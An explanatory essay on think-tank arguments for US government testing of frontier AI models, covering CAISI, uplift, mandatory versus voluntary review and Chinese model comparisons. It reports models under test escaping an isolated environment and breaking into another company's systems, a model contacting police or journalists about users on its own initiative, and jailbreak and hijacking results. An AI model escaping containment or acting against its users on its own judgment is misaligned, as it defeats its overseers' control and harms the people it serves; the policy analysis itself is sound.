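# National-security think tanks' case for government testing of frontier AI models

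## What is federal testing of a frontier AI model, and who is asking for it?

In federal testing of frontier AI models, US government staff measure what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do, chiefly whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does most of the publicly known testing, and it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Since 2023, analysts at several American think tanks have argued that the government should do more testing to protect national security and help the United States compete with China. They disagree about how much power the government should have alongside this testing.

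On May 5, 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and two other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the procedure. The developer gives CAISI a model that the public cannot yet use, frequently a version with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that normally stop a model from giving dangerous help. CAISI's evaluators test the model, in a classified facility if the work requires one, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. The developer learns of weaknesses, which it can fix if it chooses. Other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI had completed more than 40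 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not specify how many took place before a release, or whether any led a developer to change its product.

CAISI also tests models that are already in public use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested the model's skill at cyber operations (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

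### What the testers measure

A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of models the term covers keeps changing. People who want rules need a more fixed threshold. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), Senate testimony by a RAND Corporation scientist, suggested covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, several times more than any system had used by then. Under the executive order on AI testing that President Trump signed in June 2026, officials instead use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. Mingyan Liu notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order has no public definition of a "covered frontier model".

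A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do, which may include things it normally refuses to do. If a commercial chatbot declines a tester's request for working attack code, the tester learns about its safeguards but not whether it could write the code. CAISI therefore wants versions with the safeguards turned down, to understand the models' "unmitigated capabilities", in the words of Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Those capabilities matter to the public because safeguards sometimes fail. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, can use whatever ability the safeguards were blocking. Testers look for jailbreaks too, often by red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker or misuser.

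A high score on a capability evaluation does not by itself show danger. A model that can recite the symptoms of anthrax adds nothing to a library. Analysts therefore ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Measuring it properly means comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and the government has not settled how to do so. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first public draft, issued on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

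The timing of a test matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter or switch the model off after release, but Alstott told the Senate that nobody can effectively stop the spread of parameters once they are online. For open-weight models, a pre-deployment evaluation, which testers carry out before public release, is therefore the last chance for a finding to change what outsiders get.

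### Testing and the power to act on it

A test by itself does not keep a model off the market. How much a testing system burdens a developer depends on whether the developer must submit to the test and what the government may do after a bad result. Testing proposals differ widely on both points.

Voluntary testing is done under agreements that a developer may decline or leave. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and so is the framework in the June 2026 executive order, which asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before its first release.

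Mandatory testing is testing that the law requires. A developer would have to submit its model for testing, but the law could still let the developer release it whatever the result. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the White House science office and CAISI draw up a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

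Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government gives permission. American drug regulation works this way, and a slow agency can keep a harmless product off the market by not reaching a decision. Alstott came close to asking for licensing in 2023 testimony. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of frontier models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and said the government could hold back models that weren't safe enough until their developers had fixed the problems. Alstott did not call this licensing, but it would have much the same effect on a model that failed the review.

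Under an emergency remedy, by contrast, the model may stay on the market unless the government finds a specific danger, and any restriction is then temporary and targeted. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026), by a vice president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, offers the fullest design. A credible and acute threat would trigger a 72-hour review, then a temporary order, then a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. For a narrow jailbreak, the remedy might be only a patch and some monitoring.

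Rasser treats creating an evaluator and creating the legal authority to act on its findings as separate problems, a distinction that is also useful for reading the other writers. An evaluator without that authority can only report what it finds. Rasser saw authority used without an evaluator in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two models from the developer Anthropic under export-control law. It did so after a report of a jailbreak that, as far as the public record shows, no independent party had checked.

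The categories overlap. Rasser's "mandatory pre-release gate" would also make every frontier developer wait for a 30-day review before releasing a model. But while a license applicant has to satisfy the government first, Rasser's plan would put the burden of proof on the government, which could keep a restriction in place only if it produced an independently validated finding.

### CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards and is not a regulator. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. In the Department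 of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Under the new mission, the center would continue national-security testing and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and resist what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

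The center may "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and help industry write voluntary standards, but it cannot demand a model, fine a company that refuses, or delay a release. Rasser, who wants Congress to build a permanent agency around the center, concedes to critics that its remit has changed with the administration and that the commerce secretary can remove its leaders at will.

In the autumn of 2026, an executive order made "super intelligence" the federal term for AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Nearly everything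 think tanks have written about the center uses the older name, CAISI.

The center's place in the government is less settled than its duties. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. By November 8, White House influence over the center's staff had become a public concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same report, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift appeared about two weeks later.

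### The groups and how they came to the subject

The argument for federal testing has roots in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. One of its many recommendations was that NIST supply standards, metrics and tools for judging how far an AI system could be trusted. The commission was thinking mainly of systems that defense and intelligence agencies would use themselves, and the idea of testing private companies' products before the public could buy them came later.

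When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued its work in a private nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP addresses Congress, the executive branch and allied governments on technological rivalry with China. That background shows in Rasser's article, which presents a predictable security review as a commercial asset that would give foreign buyers a reason to choose American models. The article carries a note that Rasser is writing in a personal capacity.

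The idea of testing commercial models reached Congress in 2023, in the hearings that followed the success of ChatGPT. Several of the witnesses came from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has worked for the US government for some 75 years and manages four federally funded research centers on national and homeland security. Its president, Jason Matheny, who had served on the Commission on Artificial Intelligence, testified that year. Alstott, who had worked at the White House and in the intelligence community, testified after him, on September 19, before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. RAND typically contributes technical analysis of the threat, especially in biology. Alstott used that analysis to argue for oversight throughout a model's life: a risk assessment before training, tests at intervals during training, and a safety review before deployment. RAND witnesses give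 their own opinions when they testify, so Alstott's proposal does not show that RAND favors licensing.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank founded in 2007, writes for defense and foreign-policy officials of both parties. It takes no institutional positions, so its reports present the views of the people who wrote them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, follows CNAS's typical approach of treating testing as one part of general preparedness. The report calls for three capacities in government: awareness of what new models can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and practice in responding to incidents. Testing is part of the first and would be centered at CAISI.

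The Institute for Progress (IFP), founded in 2022, is the only one of the four main groups that does not work mainly on defense. It covers science, innovation and the competence of government, and writes proposals for congressional staff and federal agencies. It specializes in working out the tasks, staff and money that a broad assignment requires. In May 2026, after new models had shown a jump in hacking ability, IFP estimated the cost of each duty that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had given CAISI. Its case for testing starts with questions that officials cannot currently answer, such as at what level of ability an open-weight model becomes an unacceptable biological risk, and whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure. Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and keep it secret from competitors, so IFP wants a government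 team that can find the answers itself.

Other think tanks have joined the call for federal testing. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, published Liu's proposal in October 2026. Liu objects that under the June order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and wants federally funded research centers to check the director's work. Others include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works only on AI; the Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes *Foreign Affairs*; and the Institute for Security and Technology, best known for its work on ransomware. The America First Policy Institute, founded in 2021 by officials from the first Trump administration, is the closest of these groups to the current administration. Rasser quotes its description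 of CAISI as "chronically underfunded".

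## Why do these groups say companies cannot do the testing alone?

AI companies already test their own models, and they employ most of the people who know how to do it. The case for a government tester therefore depends on what company testing leaves out. The think tanks' writers rarely lay their argument out in full, but most of them rely on some version of these steps:

1. The most capable models may give attackers dangerous help, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
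2. Judging how dangerous that help is takes knowledge that only the government holds, much of it classified.
3. Companies have too little commercial incentive to look for dangers whose costs would fall on the nation, or to disclose the ones they find.
4. New capabilities will surprise officials who have no evidence of their own, and those officials will then do too much or too little.
5. The government therefore needs its own capacity to test frontier models.

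These steps lead to a conclusion about what the government should be able to do, but they do not settle whether developers should have to hand over their models.

### The argument in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*

The November 2025 CNAS report by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers makes the most complete version of this argument. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government is responsible for national security while the companies have the technical expertise. They give three reasons for stronger federal action. First, private incentives are too weak. Second, working out what a new capability means for national security takes government expertise. Third, the government needs to see new capabilities early so that it can use them for defense, and it would need this even if nobody ever misused a model.

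Testing serves what the paper calls situational awareness, one of three capacities it recommends that the government build. Its main benefit is time to prepare, because many of the best responses to a dangerous model lie outside AI and are slow to put in place, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure or expanding biodefense. The paper adds that once a leading model shows some ability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models reliably show it soon afterwards. Testing one company's unreleased model therefore shows the government what many other people will soon have, which is useful even if the company releases the model unchanged.

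To build this awareness, they recommend making CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risk and giving it more money and staff. They also ask Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, because employees are often the first to notice a new danger or a failed safeguard. They propose mandatory testing only as a contingency plan.

Policy agility, their term for the ability to change rules quickly, is meant to let the government act on what it knows. A federal regulation typically takes two or three years from proposal to final form. They compare this with the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan it commissioned, during which the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. They propose a standing working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National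 Security Council. It would keep playbooks listing the legal powers available in each scenario and report to Congress, quarterly at first.

Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an AI failure or attack and learn from it. Under the proposal, federal agencies would agree on what counts as an "AI incident", rehearse their response with the companies, and review what went wrong after each serious case. Evaluators and rule-writers would then learn from the responders what they had missed.

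### Dangerous help and secret knowledge

As evidence that models may help attackers, the CNAS paper cites a test of how well models troubleshoot advanced virology experiments. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did better than 43 percent of expert virologists, and by 2025 the company's o3 model did better than 94 percent. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic report that people with few technical skills were using AI models in sophisticated cyberattacks. In a third example, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software failed to catch them.

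Some of these findings show more than others. The virology test measures how well a model answers questions, not how much it helps a novice. Microsoft's team used protein-design tools, not the general-purpose models that CAISI tests. Anthropic's report is the most direct evidence because it describes real attacks. But the first step of the argument is only that models *may* give dangerous help, and the evidence is strong enough to justify checking whether they do.

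The claim about secret knowledge is most convincing for nuclear weapons. A tester cannot judge a model's answer about weapon design without knowing the correct answer, which is often secret. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, to assess its models for nuclear risks. The CNAS paper says that the government also has unique expertise in biosecurity and cybersecurity, but it gives no comparable example from either field. Most of its evidence of biological and cyber danger comes from published work by companies and private researchers, so a good deal of useful testing evidently doesn't require secret knowledge.

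In its May 2026 paper on CAISI, IFP concedes that industry "already excels" at testing general capabilities and that people outside government can do much of the work of building tests for hidden backdoors and resistance to attack. It expects CAISI to need other agencies' help mainly for tests that involve chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. IFP still wants CAISI to run some general tests as an independent check on the companies.

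Some developers accept that the government has capabilities they lack. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law listed classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defense and secure computing among those that no company can replicate. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) agrees that these are real assets but doubts that the government can use them yet. Staff at CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, would need clearances to see classified material, and other agencies would need a way to feed it into CAISI's tests. Khan says such arrangements do not exist "in usable form". That may be too strong, since NIST had described classified, multi-agency testing a month earlier. But NIST did not say how often this testing happened or how much classified information the testers received.

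Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust, because outsiders cannot check a classified test. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI systems are getting more powerful* therefore calls on CAISI to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones.

### Will companies look, and will they tell?

The CNAS paper predicts that voluntary disclosure will weaken as it becomes more burdensome. A promise to guard against dangerous capabilities required little of companies while those capabilities were hypothetical. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were adding biosecurity safeguards to their newest systems, and later models may require more expensive safeguards or a delayed launch while competitors race to release their own. Its main example of slipping commitments is Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and on the part that outside groups,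 including governments, played in assessing the risks. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a short model card three weeks after the launch and took more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

Looking hard for faults and publishing them can also make a developer's product seem worse than that of a competitor that keeps quiet. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests found similar behavior in several competitors' models.

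The report's most striking claim is that a frontier developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives assessments, because of possible liability and regulation. This claim also has the thinnest support, since its only source is an anonymous participant in a private roundtable on May 30, 2025. The advice is plausible because a bad test result could later help prove that a company knew of a danger, but nothing in the report corroborates it.

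So far, participation in federal testing has grown. In November 2025 the paper noted that the latest model cards from Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government. Six months later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because six months is a short time and signing an agreement does not show how much a company shares. But companies also benefit from being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that work with CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks. The incentive to accept expert help therefore seems stronger than the paper suggests. Its argument about the incentive to publish bad news is more convincing.

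OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 models it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan complain that policymakers often learn of such incidents only when a company chooses to reveal them. By their account, however, OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in until Hugging Face described it publicly, roughly a week later. If so, a stronger incentive to disclose would not have led OpenAI to report it any sooner.

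Developers pick the tests for a new model, write the system card describing them and decide what to leave out. They do disclose some serious risks; CNAS's timeline includes OpenAI's July 2025 assessment that its ChatGPT Agent had high-risk biological and chemical capabilities. But Khan points out that even the annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint would check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public reports were complete.

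System cards also provide some of the best evidence that government testers add something. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute, but none found by CAISI. The cards are therefore better evidence for government testing in general than for CAISI in particular.

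### Surprise in Washington

IFP describes an "information asymmetry" between industry and government. Companies keep some information secret, and officials also miss much of what is public because it circulates among experts and seldom reaches the agencies. IFP says policymakers get few briefings and that these are high-level and "sanitized", though it gives no example of a sanitized briefing. Some important questions go unanswered because nobody has the staff to work on them. IFP's example is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

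Its evidence that the government was surprised is more concrete. When Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in the spring of 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

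A year earlier, Fist (2025), IFP's director of emerging technology policy, told a House subcommittee about a similar surprise. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in the winter of 2024–25, officials at first had only DeepSeek's own account of what the models could do. Fist wanted a federal team that could predict the abilities of unreleased models, interpret foreign chip specifications and combine the results with intelligence reports. Fist said the people best qualified for this work were often in their twenties and almost all outside government.

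Both cases show that the government was unprepared, but it is less clear that a lack of test results was to blame. DeepSeek had published its research, as Fist told the subcommittee, and IFP itself says the jump in hacking ability came after more than a year of warnings. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes the same pattern in foreign policy, where officials foresaw many of the trends behind recent crises but mostly failed to plan for their worst consequences. Better analysts and plans might have prevented much of the surprise without access to unreleased models. The government needs that access only to learn what the companies keep secret.

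The claim that uninformed officials will also overreact has even less support. The CNAS paper cites the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, asked for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. It argues that a pause would have deprived the country of major breakthroughs, but policymakers never imposed one. The paper also warns that a serious accident would set American AI back by provoking a public backlash. Neither example shows that officials with test results respond more sensibly than officials without them.

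When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials could consult a government tester, CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that the center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet the evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Also in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Like CAISI, Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, but Transformer judges it more influential, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

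The CNAS and IFP proposals both allow for the possibility that good evidence will not be enough. Writing for CNAS in 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers said that awareness of a threat is "necessary, but not sufficient", which is why their plan includes the working group and the playbooks. In an August 2026 paper on the automation of AI research, IFP asked Congress to empower CAISI to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. These measures are reasonable, but they make the case for testing depend on reforms that testing alone will not bring about.

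### Could private evaluators do the work?

Testers need secret information, but they don't have to be government employees to get it. The CNAS paper points out that the government already shares sensitive data with federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run under long-term arrangements. There were 44 of these centers in November 2025. One, operated by the MITRE Corporation, supports the Commerce Department's work on cybersecurity. The paper argues that such centers should help CAISI but not replace its staff, because so much of the work is classified that the government will have to limit what outsiders do. This reason is weak, since the paper favors the centers for their access to sensitive information.

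*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in other industries, nearly all American, and ranks them by how involved public bodies are. Government takes a larger part where the possible harm to outsiders is severe and uncertain, where checking a company's claims is expensive, and where the information is sensitive. Aviation safety and nuclear-plant cybersecurity fit that description. For radio-frequency devices, which are less dangerous and far more numerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors.

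Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. They would have public bodies, or outside experts whom the government appoints, run tests that bear on national security, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could review a company's management and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. The study only partly supports the think tanks' position, because it describes how governments divide the work without measuring which arrangement catches more dangers, and because it would allow private testers with clearances, provided that the government chooses them.

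Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor is a harder problem than clearances. Khan notes that an auditor paid by the company has a conflict of interest, and that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI today. Private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Khan argues that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent, though a mixed system may make sense if the number of models grows.

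In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh share the worry about independence and favor private auditors. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. They propose a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to companies. CAISI's recent history gives them some support. In the spring of 2026, its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, was removed after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

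The administration has been developing its own approach to private oversight. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The conflict of interest that Khan describes remains because the companies do the hiring. Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse is one way to remove it.

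### Being able to test and having to submit

If the argument succeeds, the government should have the staff, computers and secret information needed to test a frontier model. These are enough to test open-weight models. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones without needing the company's cooperation. To test an unreleased commercial model, the government also needs the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

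The case for such a law also assumes that developers will refuse to take part or will hold back something important. The evidence for this forecast about incentives is mixed. CNAS proposes building the capacity now and only planning for compulsion. IFP likewise separates its request for CAISI funding from the duties it would place on companies, which include incident reporting and transparency about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Scanlon and Egan also call for mandatory incident reporting. A company could meet these reporting duties without giving the government a model to test.

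Fist questions how much testing before release can achieve, whether or not the law requires it. Developers around the world quickly publish open versions of new capabilities, so holding back one American model will probably not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long. Fist would use the time before release for "pre-deployment hardening", in which a company warns the government and infrastructure operators about a new hacking ability and uses its model to find and repair vulnerable software. This would require companies to share information early, but the government would not need the power to stop a release.

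Requiring tests also has a weakness if the government lacks the capacity to run them, as OpenAI's blueprint shows. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center was ready. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that this rule would make the requirement weakest when CAISI had the least capacity.

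## How could testing be compatible with competing against China?

Critics of pre-release testing think it helps China by delaying American developers. Suppose that an American company finishes a model in March and federal evaluators at CAISI keep it until April. Its Chinese competitors don't have to wait, so they spend that month releasing and selling their own models, which are often cheaper. The American company loses customers to them and has less revenue to spend on its next model, and the United States has less influence over how the world uses AI.

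Some evidence supports the commercial part of this objection. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes a warning from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." The education company DeepLearning.AI made the same complaint in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* and added that large companies might use mandatory tests to hold back open-source competitors. It would prefer the market to develop the tests. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, would accept a review that took "a few days or a few weeks" but not a slow bureaucracy.

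Chinese developers do face some government review, contrary to the objection's premise. Carvao explains that under China's 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps the registries. Political control is a major purpose of these rules, which require models to align with the "core values of socialism," as IFP noted in a 2025 submission to the White House. A model could meet that requirement and still be good at writing code for cyberattacks.

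China may be starting to worry about the same dangers as the United States. The Wire China (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company did this voluntarily and might not do the same for its next model.

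### How far behind are Chinese models?

A month's delay matters more if the American lead is four months than if it is a year. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are one of the main sources of evidence on the size of that lead, and think tanks also cite them as a reason to fund the center.

The first of these evaluations, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

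By the following spring, DeepSeek had become more competitive on price. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that CAISI judged similar enough in ability and price. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. It was still about eight months behind the best American models in overall ability.

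CAISI estimated that lag using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The probability that model *i*, with ability θᵢ, solves task *j*, with difficulty δⱼ, is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looked for the date when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

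In its own report, DeepSeek had put the model level with American models that were only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results, and developers cannot train their models on tests they haven't seen. CAISI's estimate is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's, though weighting the five subjects differently would change the number of months.

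The gap was smaller for the next Chinese model CAISI tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025. In cyber operations, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026, a lag of only four months. Britain's AI Security Institute reached the same result on narrow cyber tasks.

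In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber operations only. NIST reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 looked stronger on broader tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that it ranked third on an independent index of general ability, behind two American models.

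Other measures make the American lead look even smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. On Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers, the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. The percentage appears to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower score, a calculation that means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That advantage is small, but Arena measures which answers users prefer, while CAISI's tests measure whether a model can complete difficult tasks.

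CAISI has also drawn criticism for publishing too little, too late. In CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), Remler complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model's launch, but the testers met that schedule by running only a small set of cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. A 72-hour assessment would probably have to be even narrower.

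Commerce Secretary Lutnick created a different problem when he presented the 2025 results by announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The results do show that DeepSeek was behind, but foreign governments have less reason to trust a testing office when the head of its department uses its results to advertise American products.

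### Chinese models' security and export controls

CAISI's security tests support Lutnick's warning better than its capability tests do. In 2025, software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

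By 2026 the difference was less simple. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build working exploits when CAISI presented this as an ordinary task. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, while it tested the American models with the filters their companies provide to the public. This is a fair comparison for someone who downloads the Chinese model, but a customer using it through Z.ai's service might get different results.

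For the tests of ability, by contrast, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with those filters turned off. Most attackers cannot get these versions, so the American lead in what an attacker can use is smaller than the lead CAISI measured.

In its 2025 submission, IFP recommended that a federal team like the one Fist described to Congress also help officials set the technical thresholds in export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials need to know whether the restrictions are slowing Chinese developers. CAISI's estimates help, but they cannot isolate the effect of the chip restrictions. A Chinese model might improve because its developer smuggled chips, rented computers abroad, or trained the model on the outputs of an American one, a practice known as distillation. To know which of these happened, officials would also need intelligence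 about how the developer built the model.

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), Remler proposes using CAISI's findings as evidence for a campaign to "degrade China's AI developers." As of June 2026, the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024, despite those findings.

This is a good reason to pay for skilled government testers, but not to make American companies delay releases, because CAISI can test Chinese models without holding up American ones.

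### What would a 30-day review cost?

Rasser argues that a 30-day review before release would cause little delay because it would happen mostly in parallel with tests developers already run. The actual delay would depend on how long those tests take and when the government gets the model.

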